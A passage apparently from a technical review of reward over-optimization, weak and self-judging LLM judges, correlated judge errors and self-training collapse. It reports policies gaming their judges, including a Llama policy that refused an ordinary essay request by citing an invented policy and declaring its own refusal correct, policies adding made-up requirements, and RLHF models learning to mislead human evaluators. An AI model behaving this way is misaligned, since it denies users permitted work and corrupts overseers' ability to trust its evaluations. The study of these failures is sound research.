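Here $d$ is the policy's distance from where it started, measured as the square root of the KL divergence, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the proxy's size and how much data it learned from. The gain peaks at $d^*=e^{a/b-1}$, where it equals $b\,d^*$, and falls back to zero at $e\,d^*$. The whole improvement is therefore gone once the KL divergence reaches about 7.4 times its value at the peak. A developer can't use the curve to decide when to stop, because estimating $a$ and $b$ takes gold scores, and anyone who had those would train on them.

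Gao and colleagues reported two other results that matter for weak judges. A KL penalty gave no measurable improvement in the gold reward available at a given distance. And larger policies gained less from the proxy but over-optimized it by about the same amount as smaller ones. (That comparison used only two policy sizes.)

Later work found the same problem in algorithms that skip the reward model and train the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that the formula also fits these algorithms, using GPT-4's preferences in place of gold reward. Correcting for the policy's tendency to write longer answers didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

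Over-optimization can occur without training. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), Zhou had a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, write 16 programs for each of 120 recent coding problems and score them itself. With a single program per problem, the model's acceptance rate exceeded the true pass rate by 20 percentage points. Selecting the highest-scoring of the 16 widened that gap to 59 points, while the share of programs that passed hidden tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

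### Weak in itself, or weaker than the policy?

Training with a weaker judge may go wrong because of the gap in ability between judge and policy, but the judge's own ability might matter more, whatever the policy can do. Separating these explanations requires pairs of models with similar gaps but different judges. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained 12 combinations of policy and judge on grade-school mathematics problems. The judge saw the problem and the proposed solution but no answer key, and its confidence that the answer was correct served as the reward.

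The table covers the smaller of the two policies, which has half a billion parameters. AUC is the chance that the judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. "Wrong answers accepted" is measured at the threshold where the judge initially accepted 80% of correct answers.

| Judge | AUC at start | Wrong answers accepted: start | Wrong answers accepted: steps 101–150 | Policy's accuracy: start | Policy's accuracy: step 150 |
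|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.740 | 45% | 99% | 33% | 9% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.759 | 43% | 99% | 33% | 2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.762 | 45% | 91% | 33% | 11% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.829 | 27% | 89% | 33% | 21% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.842 | 28% | 76% | 33% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.844 | 27% | 86% | 33% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.885 | 16% | 47% | 33% | 33% |

All of these judges are larger than the policy, some by a factor of 15, but none detectably improved it. A typical answer from late in training is fluent and nearly right. For example, the Qwen2.5-7B judge accepted an answer from the larger policy in which every step is correct except the last, which adds 5, 8 and 28 and gets 31 instead of 41.

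Unlike Gao and colleagues' curve, this result shows no clear initial rise in accuracy on new problems. The training recipe may be part of the reason. When Wang used the true answers as the reward, the larger policy (1.5 billion parameters) gained 5.4 points, but the smaller one showed no detectable gain, so the smaller policy's flat accuracy under the better judges can't be attributed to those judges. This doesn't explain why accuracy fell under the weaker judges.

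Across the 12 combinations, judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start led to less eventual damage (a rank correlation of −0.69). The judge's advantage over its policy in size and skill was a weaker predictor. One judge with a larger advantage started accepting large numbers of wrong answers 3.5 times sooner than a more accurate judge with a smaller advantage. But 12 combinations with two to four runs each are too few to formally separate the two explanations.

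Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved the problems about as well (58.5% against the policy's 61%), so the experiment barely tests a weaker judge. The smaller judge did no worse than one the same size as the policy, but both ended up accepting about 98% of wrong answers, so it could hardly have done worse. Kenton and colleagues did train against a judge weaker than the policy in their work on debate. Wang reports that they found weakening the judge further sped up the hacking.

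### Judges that reason before scoring

A natural way to strengthen a judge is to let it reason before scoring. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this on general instructions, which have no answer key. Following Gao and colleagues, they used the open-weight reasoning model gpt-oss-120b as a gold judge to score responses from 0 to 9. They trained Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on about 164,000 of these scores.

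The non-reasoning judges learned to predict the score directly. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning and scores, and were then trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded scores close to the gold judge's. The trained judges then supplied the reward for training three policies (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) for up to 1,200 steps, while the gold judge scored the policies' responses to 1,000 separate prompts.

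Every type of judge ended up giving its policies almost the maximum score. The gold judge's scores split them:

| Judge that supplied the reward | Agreement with gold judge before policy training | Gold score late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Falls |
| 14B, no reasoning, given gold-written rubrics | 89.7 | Falls |
| 8B, reasoning learned by reinforcement only | 86.0 | Falls |
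| 4B, reasoning imitated from gold judge | 85.9 | Climbs |
| 8B, reasoning imitated from gold judge | 89.3 | Climbs |

(Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, on a scale where 100 is perfect.) The second column, the kind of number developers use to choose judges, does not predict the third. Two reasoning judges with nearly the same agreement, 85.9 and 86.0, led to opposite results. Larger non-reasoning judges raised the peak and delayed the fall but never prevented it. None of the four KL penalty strengths that the team tried with the largest non-reasoning judge prevented it either, which agrees with Gao and colleagues' 2022 result.

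The Llama policy's responses cast doubt on this apparent success for reasoning judges. Asked for at least 350 words on habits that lead to success, it refused, citing a "platform policy". It then added a line marking the end of the response, a note that the response had correctly refused the task, and a made-up policy that forbade essays, personal development plans and texts of 350 words. The gold judge reasoned that this invented policy disallowed the essay, so the refusal was correct and deserved a 9. Liu, Yu and colleagues inspected more than 100 responses from the Llama policy and found the same strategy in all of them.

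The gold score had climbed because the policy had found a strategy that misled the gold judge as well. The policy never trained on the gold judge's scores, but the small judges had presumably learned to reason as the gold judge does and picked up the same weakness. The gold scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly, which is consistent with the policy having discovered a trick. The judge already had instructions to give very poor marks to responses designed to win a high score, and adding rules aimed at this exact strategy didn't stop it.

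The trick also worked on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark in which a language model, here GPT-4.1, compares each response with one from a baseline model. The Llama policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, above Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and just below OpenAI's o3 (92.4%), but only 39.1% on the harder technical prompts. A second Llama policy, trained with a judge that compared pairs of responses, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the hard prompts, where o3 scored 86.8%. This second policy added invented requirements to the user's request and then met them, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as the user's own.

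The high benchmark score was not independent evidence of quality, because the benchmark's judge shared the weakness that training had exploited. This was true even though that judge came from a different developer family than the judge that supplied the reward and used a different scoring format. The Llama policy, with only 8 billion parameters, had exploited a weakness in two much stronger judges. The other two policies, trained in the same way, did not reach the same benchmark scores, so we shouldn't expect every run to find an exploit this general. But anyone who looked only at the scores would have picked the Llama policy as the best of the three.

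### People as judges

Human evaluators can also approve of wrong answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used RLHF to train models on a question-answering task and a programming task, and asked people to evaluate the answers. The training made the answers more convincing but not more correct, and the evaluators approved wrong answers more often.

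One explanation is that the training reward was imperfect and led the model to exploit the evaluators' weaknesses. To test this, the team repeated the training with an oracle reward that reflected actual correctness, and had people evaluate answers to 160 of the original 250 questions. Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell, and approvals of wrong answers increased much less than before. On the question-answering task, the explanations were generally unconvincing because the training had not rewarded good explanations, and evaluators often said they were unsure. On the programming task, evaluators became more confident and better calibrated. Most of the harm therefore came from the imperfect reward, which the model could earn by persuading people.

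The 2026 experiments by Zhou and Wang are a loose follow-up, with language models in place of the human evaluators. They show that the pattern carries over to model judges, but not how today's much stronger policies would fare with human judges.

### Why a panel of judges shares the problem

Taking a majority vote among several judges reduces their independent errors but not the errors they all share. Suppose three judges each give the wrong verdict on 20% of answers. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only 10.4% of the time, and adding more judges drives that figure towards zero. Now suppose 16% of answers mislead every judge and the remaining errors are independent. Each judge is still wrong 20% of the time, but the majority is wrong on 16.6% of answers, and adding judges cannot bring that below 16%. Training makes the shared errors more common, because they still earn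 reward when the panel votes.

Real judges share many errors, even when their designs differ. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three language model judges from different companies with two "decision models", which return probabilities over a fixed list of verdicts and write no reasoning. All five judged the same 5,003 human-labeled items from seven benchmarks.

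To test this, they took 84 items on which one of the decision models, Jev, was confidently wrong. Of the three language models' 252 verdicts on these items, 96.0% repeated Jev's wrong answer. If the errors had been independent, 50.3% would have. That baseline is high because it allows for habits such as marking everyone a little too low. For the other decision model, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. Using more reasoning effort or more expensive versions of the judges gave similar results, and no jury did significantly better than its best single member.

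Some of these "errors" may come from problems with the labels. Among items with several human raters, most of Jev's confident errors were on items the raters disagreed about, and the judges may not have known the raters' conventions. Rao and Callison-Burch also trained no policies, but they tested the assumption that voting relies on and found that it did not hold.

This problem may get worse as models improve. Rao and Callison-Burch report that *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. They also report that Kim and colleagues examined more than 350 models and found highly correlated errors among the larger and more accurate ones, even those from different providers.

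Zhou tested panels under training pressure. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered grade-school mathematics problems, judged its own answers and trained on its verdicts. A restricted answer format kept its accuracy near 20%. Training raised its acceptance rate from 72% to 94% and left accuracy where it was. Two judges from other families, which had played no part in the training, then scored the same answers:

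| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (supplied the reward) | 65% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| All three must accept | 44% | 55% |

In this run, even a panel that required all three judges to accept an answer passed more than half of the wrong ones, and the average over three runs was 65%. Shared errors explain only part of this, because three independent judges with the same individual acceptance rates would still all accept about 47% of the wrong answers after training. More worryingly, all three rates rose although the policy had trained against only one judge, so it had learned something that makes wrong answers convincing in general.

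When the panel supplied the training reward, the policy learned to satisfy all three judges at once, and the share of its wrong answers that they unanimously accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, a larger judge kept out of training, rose from 56% to 85%. A panel can still help when at least one member reliably rejects the trick that the others miss and the voting rule lets that member's objection count. These results are evidence against assuming that models from three companies provide three independent opinions.

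### When a weaker judge is good enough

This doesn't mean that a judge has to be better than the policy at solving the task. Assumption (b) concerns judging, and Wang's results suggest that the damage depends on how well the judge can tell the policy's right answers from its wrong ones. Parameter count is a poor guide to that ability. In Wang's experiment, the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ended up accepting 47%, 76% and 89% of the same small policy's wrong answers.

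A judge's procedure can matter more than the choice of judge. Zhou first told the Qwen3-4B judge to recompute each solution and reject it if uncertain, but it still accepted 72% of the trained policy's wrong answers. When the judge then had to write down its own answer before comparing, with the proposed solution still in view, that rate fell to 1.2%. The judge could already solve most of these problems, but under the first instruction the proposed solution had swayed its verdicts.

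The judge's own accuracy limits this remedy. If the judge works out its own answer independently and accepts only a match, a wrong answer passes only when the judge makes the same mistake. A judge that solves 93% of problems can therefore accept at most 7% of wrong answers. In a further test, the same 4-billion-parameter judge kept a 12-billion-parameter Gemma policy from exploiting it in all three runs and accepted about 0.5% of wrong answers.

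But the judge in that test was smaller without being weaker, because it could reason at length and the policy got fewer than a quarter of the problems right. On the harder coding problems, solving the problem before judging helped an 8-billion-parameter judge and slightly hurt the 1.7-billion-parameter one, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. A judge that works this way uses its own answers as the key. It rejects correct answers to any problem it gets wrong, so it gives the policy no useful signal on problems that only the policy can solve. The method also needs a final answer to match, which a research plan doesn't have.

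Some judges can recognize flaws but can't certify that an answer has none. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proposes a training method for such judges. It makes rejected answers less likely and treats accepted ones as unlabelled, so a wrong answer that the judge accepts gets no direct reward. The paper reports gains over standard RLVR, but for automatic verifiers whose rejections can be trusted, which excludes a judge that also rejects good answers it doesn't understand.

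The other option is to train the judge. In Liu, Yu and colleagues' study, training a non-reasoning 14-billion-parameter judge on the gold scores raised its agreement with the gold judge from 41.7 to 87.8. Agreement also rose with longer reasoning, from 79.9 when judges averaged 43 tokens of reasoning to 89.3 when they averaged 982, and the judges that reasoned least led to the worst hacking. But these gains were measured on a fixed set of answers, and the policies still learned to exploit the improved judges. Wang reports that Huang and colleagues found that more accurate model-based checkers of mathematics, especially fine-tuned ones, could still be exploited during reinforcement learning.

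*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) reports that a judge gives better results when it is trained on responses sampled from the policy it will score. The strongest example of what a well-trained judge can support is Shao and colleagues' proof judge, which was trained on mathematicians' scores of machine-written proofs.

In the numerical example, retraining the judge to give convincing errors a 5 instead of a 9 would raise the share of correct answers at $1/\beta=1$ from 40% to 96%. Training would then favor the next kind of answer that the judge overrates, so one round of retraining is unlikely to be enough. Each round also needs labels from a person or system that can recognize the convincing errors. Shao and colleagues had mathematicians do this at the start. The judge can't supply the labels by scoring those answers again in the same way, because it gave them a 9.

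## Can a model improve by trusting its own judgement?

When no better judge is available, a developer can ask the model to judge its own answers. This adds no outside information, so any improvement must come from knowledge the model already has but doesn't use when it writes. For example, a model might give the wrong year for a battle but recognize the mistake when asked to check it. The developer could then train the model only on the answers it judges to be correct.

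### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this idea into something measurable. Let $J(f)$ be the average score of a model $f$ against ground truth. A judge $g$, which may be the same model, scores each answer, and a function $w$ turns the scores into weights. Multiplying each answer's probability by its weight and rescaling gives a new distribution $f_w$. The *generation-verification gap* is the resulting gain:

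$$f_w(y\mid x)\;\propto\; f(y\mid x)\,w\big(\hat u_g(x,y)\big),\qquad \mathrm{gap}(f,g)=J(f_w)-J(f).$$

Suppose a model gives four answers to a question, each 25% of the time, and only the first is correct. It marks them 9, 8, 4 and 3 out of 10, and the developer keeps those with at least 8. Accuracy rises from 25% to 50%, so the gap is 25 points. If the model had marked them 4, 8, 9 and 3, the filter would have dropped the only correct answer, and the gap would be −25 points. If it had given all four the same mark, the gap would be zero.

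For a single question, the gap is $\mathrm{Cov}(w,u)/\mathbb{E}[w]$, where $u$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and both the covariance and the expectation are taken over the model's own answers. The gap is positive exactly when correct answers get more weight on average than wrong ones. If the model never writes a correct answer, $u$ is always 0, so no judge can make the gap positive.

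Calculating the gap requires $u$, which is ground truth. A developer without an answer key can reweight the answers but can't find out whether this helped.

### Where the gap appears and how quickly it closes

Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers per question from base models (models with no post-training) in the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, and had each model judge its own answers in several ways. In the simplest, the score was the probability the model gave to the label "Correct". In another, the model reasoned about the answer and then marked it from 1 to 10. (Every model's most common mark was 10.)

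On two sets of mathematics problems, medium-sized and large models had a positive gap when they reasoned before judging. For weaker models, such as Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B, the gap was zero or negative with nearly every method, although they solved some of the problems.

The *relative* gap divides each question's gain by the distance left to a perfect score. With some judging methods, it rose steadily with pretraining compute. The absolute gap showed no such trend, presumably because a stronger model has fewer mistakes to filter out. When Song and colleagues varied the writer and the judge separately, the gap grew with better judges and shrank with better writers. A small model judging a larger one did not reliably produce a positive gap.

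The task also mattered a great deal. The table gives results for two Qwen-2 models on trivia questions and on 4-by-4 sudoku.

| Task | Model | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 7B | 29.1% | 0.8 points at best |
| Trivia | 72B | 41.5% | 0.3 points at best |
| Sudoku | 7B | 2.1% | −0.1 points |
| Sudoku | 72B | 8.8% | 17.0 points |

On trivia, a model that doesn't know the answer usually can't check it either. On sudoku, the earlier example of a task that is easier to check than to solve, the largest model tripled its accuracy by filtering, but the smaller models gained nothing because they couldn't do the check. Song and colleagues suspect that the pretraining data contained plenty of checked mathematics but few checked sudokus. Whether a model improves therefore depends on how well that model can check, which is hard to predict from how difficult checking is in principle.

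They then trained four Qwen-1.5 models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, on the answers that passed, and repeated the process. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds at every model size. The chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct, known as *pass@k*, rose for small $k$ but fell for large $k$, because the models had become more likely to give their usual answers and had lost some rare correct ones.

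After the first round, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models improved by more than filtering could explain, because they had also learned to write their answers in the format that the marking program required.

### A model of the ceiling

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, describe the whole course of such training with two equations. Let $U_s$ be the model's average uncertainty about the answers it writes, and $U_v$ its average uncertainty about the answers it picks as the best of several. Lower is better for both. The gap between them drives both down:

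$$\frac{dU_s}{dt}=-\alpha E,\qquad \frac{dU_v}{dt}=-\beta E,\qquad E\approx k\,(U_s-U_v)-b .$$

The model assumes that writing improves faster than picking ($\alpha>\beta$), so the gap shrinks as training goes on, and the pressure to improve shrinks with it. The solution is an exponential approach to a limit:

$$U_s(t)=U_{s,\infty}+(U_{s,0}-U_{s,\infty})\,e^{-k(\alpha-\beta)t}.$$

With $\alpha=2$, $\beta=1$, $k=1$, $b=0$ and starting values $U_s=1.0$ and $U_v=0.7$, both $U_s$ and $U_v end at 0.4. The first epoch (one pass through the training questions) brings 63% of the total gain, and the first three bring 95%. A wider starting gap between $U_s$ and $U_v$ would lower the final uncertainty.

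The equations come from an analogy with potential energy in physics, not from an analysis of how networks learn, so the evidence for them is that the curves fit. A more serious limitation is that $U$ measures how improbable the model's answers are by its own estimate, so it also falls when the model assigns higher probability to wrong answers. The ceiling in these equations is therefore on confidence, and correctness may or may not rise with it. Sun, Liang and colleagues also find that limited help from an outside judge improves the final result about equally whether it comes early or late in training.

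### Recognizing a fact and checking an argument

The near-zero gap on trivia seems to conflict with a more recent result. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight open models 150 invented facts, such as the cure for an invented disease. Throughout training, they tested whether each model could state a fact and whether it could accept the true version and reject a false one. Models in every family learned to recognize the facts before they could state them. When the models then trained on unrelated facts, their ability to state the old ones collapsed, while their ability to recognize them declined more slowly. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar pattern with real share prices and basketball scores. For less well-documented years, they recognized values they couldn't produce.

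The results are compatible for two reasons. First, the factual gap is temporary, since it closes once a model has seen a fact often enough to state it. Second, the researchers supplied the candidate answers in these tests, including the true one, whereas in self-training the model generates its own. If it can't yet produce the true answer, it can't select it, even if it would recognize it, so the gap is zero by the formula above.

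After training on the new version of a fact, the models stated only the new answer but accepted both the new and the old one as correct. Such a model would be a poor judge of whether an answer is out of date.

Even recent models can also be worse at checking solutions than at solving problems. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) took correct solutions to mathematics problems and broke the reasoning by dropping a premise, shuffling the steps, removing a step or making the argument circular, while leaving a valid final answer. Nine reasoning models each solved at least 94.7% of the original problems, but the share of broken solutions they marked as flawed ranged from 25.2% for OpenAI's o1 to 83.4% for Claude Fable 5. On an easier subset, 195 people recruited online solved 80.8% of the problems and caught 74.5% of the broken solutions.

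The models often solved the problem themselves, found that the answer matched, and then overlooked the flaw or invented a justification for it. In open-weight models, the team replaced the internal representation of the valid final answer with that of an invalid one, and the verdict often flipped, so the answer was partly causing it. Some of these flaws are a matter of convention, since people did little better than chance on the missing steps and a reader may reasonably fill in a small gap. Zhou's remedy, having the judge solve the problem first, would not help here because it checks only the final answer. A model that judges its own work this way will reward bad arguments that reach true conclusions.

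### Rewards from agreement and confidence

Some methods skip the explicit judgement and reward signs that the model is sure. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) calls a reward *intrinsic* if it comes only from the model's own outputs and probabilities, and *external* if it comes from something like a program, a proof checker or a body of existing text. Intrinsic rewards are based on either agreement among several of the model's answers or its confidence in a single answer.

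| Reward | Value for an answer $y$ | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1 if the final answer is the most common one in the group, otherwise 0 | Agreement with the model's other answers |
| Self-certainty | $\frac{1}{\lvert y\rvert}\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(U\,\Vert\,\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$ | Next-word probabilities far from the uniform distribution $U$ |
| Low entropy | $-\frac{1}{\lvert y\rvert}\sum_t H\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$ | Little uncertainty about each next word |

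(Agreement can also run across questions, as when a method looks for a set of labels that cohere with one another.)

A vote works as follows. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one 60% of the time. Over five samples, the right answer wins if it appears at least three times, which happens with probability

$$\binom{5}{3}0.6^3\,0.4^2+\binom{5}{4}0.6^4\,0.4+0.6^5\approx 0.68 .$$

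If the model is right only 40% of the time, the same formula gives 32%. With 51 samples the two figures become about 93% and 7%. Voting moves each question further from 50% in whichever direction it already leaned, and the votes themselves don't reveal which direction is the right one. (With many possible answers, the right one needs only to be the most common. It can win with 30% of the samples if the wrong ones are scattered.)

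Majority voting uses information from pretraining, which has made right answers more common than wrong ones on many questions. On the remaining questions, it supplies wrong labels with growing confidence.

### Why repeated updates sharpen the model

Training on the vote turns this one-off effect into a cumulative one. The best policy for a reward $r$ multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, as in the example of the 90% accurate judge. Here the reward is 1 for answers that match the vote and 0 for the rest. If a share $p_0$ of the model's answers match the vote at the start, one full update multiplies the odds of giving that answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. If the vote keeps the same winner and each update starts from the latest model, then after $k$ updates

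$$\frac{p_k}{1-p_k}=e^{k/\beta}\,\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}.$$

Let $e^{1/\beta}=2$. An answer that starts at 60% goes to 75%, 86% and 92% over three updates. Accuracy rises with it if that answer is right, but if the right answer was the one at 40%, accuracy falls to 25%, 14% and 8%. In the limit, the model gives the original majority answer every time. This is *sharpening*, in which training concentrates the model on answers it already favoured without adding new information.

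Rewarding a model's confidence has the same result. If the reward is the logarithm of an answer's own probability, the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\,1+1/\beta}$. With $\beta=1$, this squares each probability and rescales, so two answers with probabilities of 60% and 40% move to 69% and 31%.

Training takes only a small step towards each of these optima, and with few samples the vote sometimes favours a different answer. He et al. prove convergence under the assumptions that the winning answer doesn't change and that every step raises its share. A KL penalty towards the starting model would cap the total increase in the odds at a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, but at the strength they tried, $\beta=0.005$, that factor is $e^{200}$, too large to limit anything in practice. The penalty delayed collapse by about 40 steps.

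### The early rise and the later collapse

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems with a majority-vote reward. At first the model did at least as well on three competition sets as a copy trained on the true answers. Then its accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. They tuned four training settings for each of five intrinsic rewards, and the model eventually got worse under nearly every combination. The most stable combination lasted about 1,000 steps.

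The rewards failed in different ways. Rewarding an answer's total probability produced very short answers, because each extra word lowers that probability. Rewarding low average entropy produced repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. Performance declined more slowly with majority voting and self-certainty.

Using more samples per vote or a larger model ought to help, but both made the model collapse sooner. It collapsed within 180 steps with 32 samples per vote and within 220 with 16, but lasted through a full pass over the data with 8 or fewer. A larger vote measures the model's preference more reliably, so training on it sharpens that preference faster. Qwen3-4B also collapsed sooner than Qwen3-1.7B.

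To see whether training corrected the model's mistakes or only reinforced its preferences, the team trained it separately on each of 25 problems, rewarding it for confidence. In 22 cases it became more confident in its initial answer, right or wrong. In the other three, its most likely answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

The model remained stable for all 600 steps when trained on 32 or 128 problems, but collapsed when trained on 512 or more. He and colleagues suggest that a small training set changes the model only locally. In support, they report that the KL divergence from the starting model, a measure of drift, was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512.

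This makes intrinsic rewards more suitable for *test-time training*, in which a model trains on the few questions it has to answer, without seeing the answers. When a model trained on the 40 problems of the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions, its vote reward and accuracy both rose and then levelled off. Its accuracy on a second competition also rose.

He et al. found that, across seven models, those that collapsed later when the vote set their rewards gained more on the 2024 AIME from ordinary training with true answers. They measured collapse by *reward accuracy*, the share of answers for which the vote gives the same reward as the answer key. The *model collapse step* is the step at which reward accuracy falls below 1%, when nearly every answer is wrong and earns the full reward. Finding this step took less than a fifth of the tokens that the ordinary training runs needed, so it could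 be an efficient way to choose a base model.

The paper lists the collapse step as needing no ground truth. That is true of the training, but measuring the collapse step relies on reward accuracy, which the paper defines by comparing the vote with the answer key. A developer without the key would need another sign of collapse, and the vote reward would not work because it rises in both good runs and bad ones.

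In one experiment, models kept improving on a reward they supplied themselves. He and colleagues had Qwen3 models check their own answers in Countdown, a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression equal to a target number. One post-trained model's accuracy rose from just above 60% to over 80%. They class this check as external, because arithmetic determines whether an expression is right. But the model was doing the arithmetic, so the check is better seen as self-judgement on a task where checking an answer is much easier than finding one. The base version of that model succeeded with only one of the two checking prompts they tried.

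### How problems pull one another towards the same answer

Sharpening treats each problem separately, so it can't explain why more problems make collapse more likely, or why a collapsed model may give the same answer to every problem. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) proposes that the problems influence one another through shared parameters.

Consider $N$ problems, each with two possible answers, "+" and "−". Problem $i$ has log-odds $z_i=u_i+\lambda v$ of getting the answer "+". The parameter $u_i$ belongs to that problem alone, while $v$ affects every problem, like a general preference for one answer, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly. With three samples per vote, the average push on a problem that gets "+" with probability $p$ is

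$$F=p(1-p)(2p-1).$$

This pushes each problem towards the answer it already favours, and fades to nothing as the problem approaches certainty.

Suppose half the problems lean towards "+" and half towards "−", so that their pushes on $v$ cancel, and then random noise nudges $v$ slightly towards "+". While the problems are still undecided (with $p$ between 0.21 and 0.79), those leaning towards "+" move further from 50% and push harder, and those leaning towards "−" move closer to 50% and push less. The net push is now towards "+", so $v$ moves further in that direction. Once the problems are nearly certain, the effect reverses and the nudge dies out.

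The outcome is a race. Each problem's own parameter gets only $1/N$ of the training, so with more problems each one takes longer to make up its mind. The shared parameter learns from every problem, so it grows at the same rate whatever $N$ is. Adding problems therefore gives a chance bias longer to grow. Collapse begins at roughly

$$N_c\approx\frac{2.6}{\lambda^2\,\ln\big[F^\star/F(a)\big]},$$

where $F^\star\approx0.096$ is the largest value of $F$, $F(a)$ is its value at the problems' starting confidence, and 2.6 comes from fitting simulations. If $\lambda=0.1$ and every problem starts 62% sure, the formula gives about 510 problems, and Ding's simulations put the threshold at 536. In runs that collapsed, accuracy fell from 80% to 50% while the vote reward rose to 0.999.

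The theory fits the dataset sizes that He and colleagues tried. They trained for 600 steps with 32 problems per step, so a model with 32 training problems saw each one 600 times, while a model with 512 saw each one about 38 times. With only 32 problems, the model could settle on its answers early, and once all the answers in a group agree, they provide no further training signal.

Ding also trained a small Transformer (the type of network behind language models) to compare the sums of two sets of three digits, rewarding it by majority vote. When the network's design ruled out any shift common to all answers, it never collapsed. Restoring a strong common shift made nearly every run collapse. This is good evidence that such a shift can cause collapse. Predictions based on the initial network were much less reliable. In one setting where the theory predicted almost no risk, 17 of 42 runs collapsed.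 The theory also assumes that how strongly problems influence one another stays fixed, but training changed this in some other networks.

Adding a bonus for keeping the two answers equally common overall stopped the network from giving one answer to everything. But accuracy still fell to chance, because the network settled on a different rule unrelated to the sums. Ding did not test a pretrained language model, in which problems can influence one another in many more ways.

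### How far self-training falls short of true labels

Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, measured how much of the benefit of true labels a model can get by judging its own answers. The model had to solve logic puzzles by working out which people always tell the truth and which always lie. It wrote several answers, judged each one repeatedly and was trained to prefer those it had judged correct. For comparison, they ran the same training with an answer key in place of the model's verdicts. The table gives accuracy for Gemma 3 4B on puzzles with two to eight people.

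| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 31.0% |
| Own verdicts, one round | 40.7% |
| Own verdicts, with revision of rejected answers | 42.2% |
| Own verdicts, three rounds | 44.1% |
| Own verdicts, easy puzzles and then harder ones | 44.8% |
| True labels, one round | 46.6% |
| True labels, easy puzzles and then harder ones | 53.3% |

In matched comparisons, training on the model's own verdicts produced about 62% of the gain from training on true labels, both in one round and with easy puzzles first. That is a substantial improvement for a method that needs no answer key in training. However, most of the self-trained figures come from the best of several settings for how consistent the verdicts had to be. With easy puzzles first, results ranged from 40.1% to 44.8% across these settings, and choosing the best one requires an answer key.

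The chance that at least one of 32 answers was correct hardly changed, as expected from sharpening. The model gave its better answers more often but didn't learn to solve many new puzzles.

The study's best result was with Gemma 3 12B, where revision came closest to matching true labels. Revision raised accuracy from 47.5% to 52.8%, compared with 53.6% after one round of training on true labels, and the difference is within the noise. But more rounds of true labels improved the 4-billion-parameter model further, so they may also improve this one. For the 1-billion-parameter model, revision left accuracy at 7.8%, while true labels raised it to 12.5%.

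In 2023, Huang and colleagues argued in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that models reviewing their own reasoning without outside feedback often failed to improve their answers and sometimes made them worse. Small models still have this problem. Qi and colleagues found that theirs frequently changed correct answers to wrong ones during revision. Larger models can now gain from reviewing their own reasoning on some tasks, so the 2023 conclusion no longer holds in general. Whether a given model gains on a given task depends on the generation-verification gap.

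Gains were much smaller when the training questions had no simple answer to check. After training on 20,000 open-ended reasoning questions, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma rose from 75.8% to 77.4% on MATH-500 and from 31.0% to 33.2% on the logic puzzles. The researchers suspect that the model couldn't tell sound arguments from merely plausible ones, but without an answer key they couldn't rule out that the change in question type caused the smaller gains.

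### When wrong rewards raise scores

A model's accuracy can rise after self-training even when its judgements are wrong, so a rise alone doesn't show that they were good. He et al. picked 32 problems on which the model's most common answer was nearly always wrong and trained it to agree with that answer. After 100 steps, its most common answer didn't match the answer key on any training problem, but its accuracy on two sets of competition problems had risen.

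*Spurious Rewards* (2025), by Rulin Shao and colleagues, drew attention to this kind of effect. Ding cites it for the finding that even random rewards can help some base models. A random reward contains no information about which answers are right, yet in the comparison from Gupta and Joshi's review, random rewards gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B almost three quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. Only the remaining quarter or so of the gain is evidence that correct rewards mattered.

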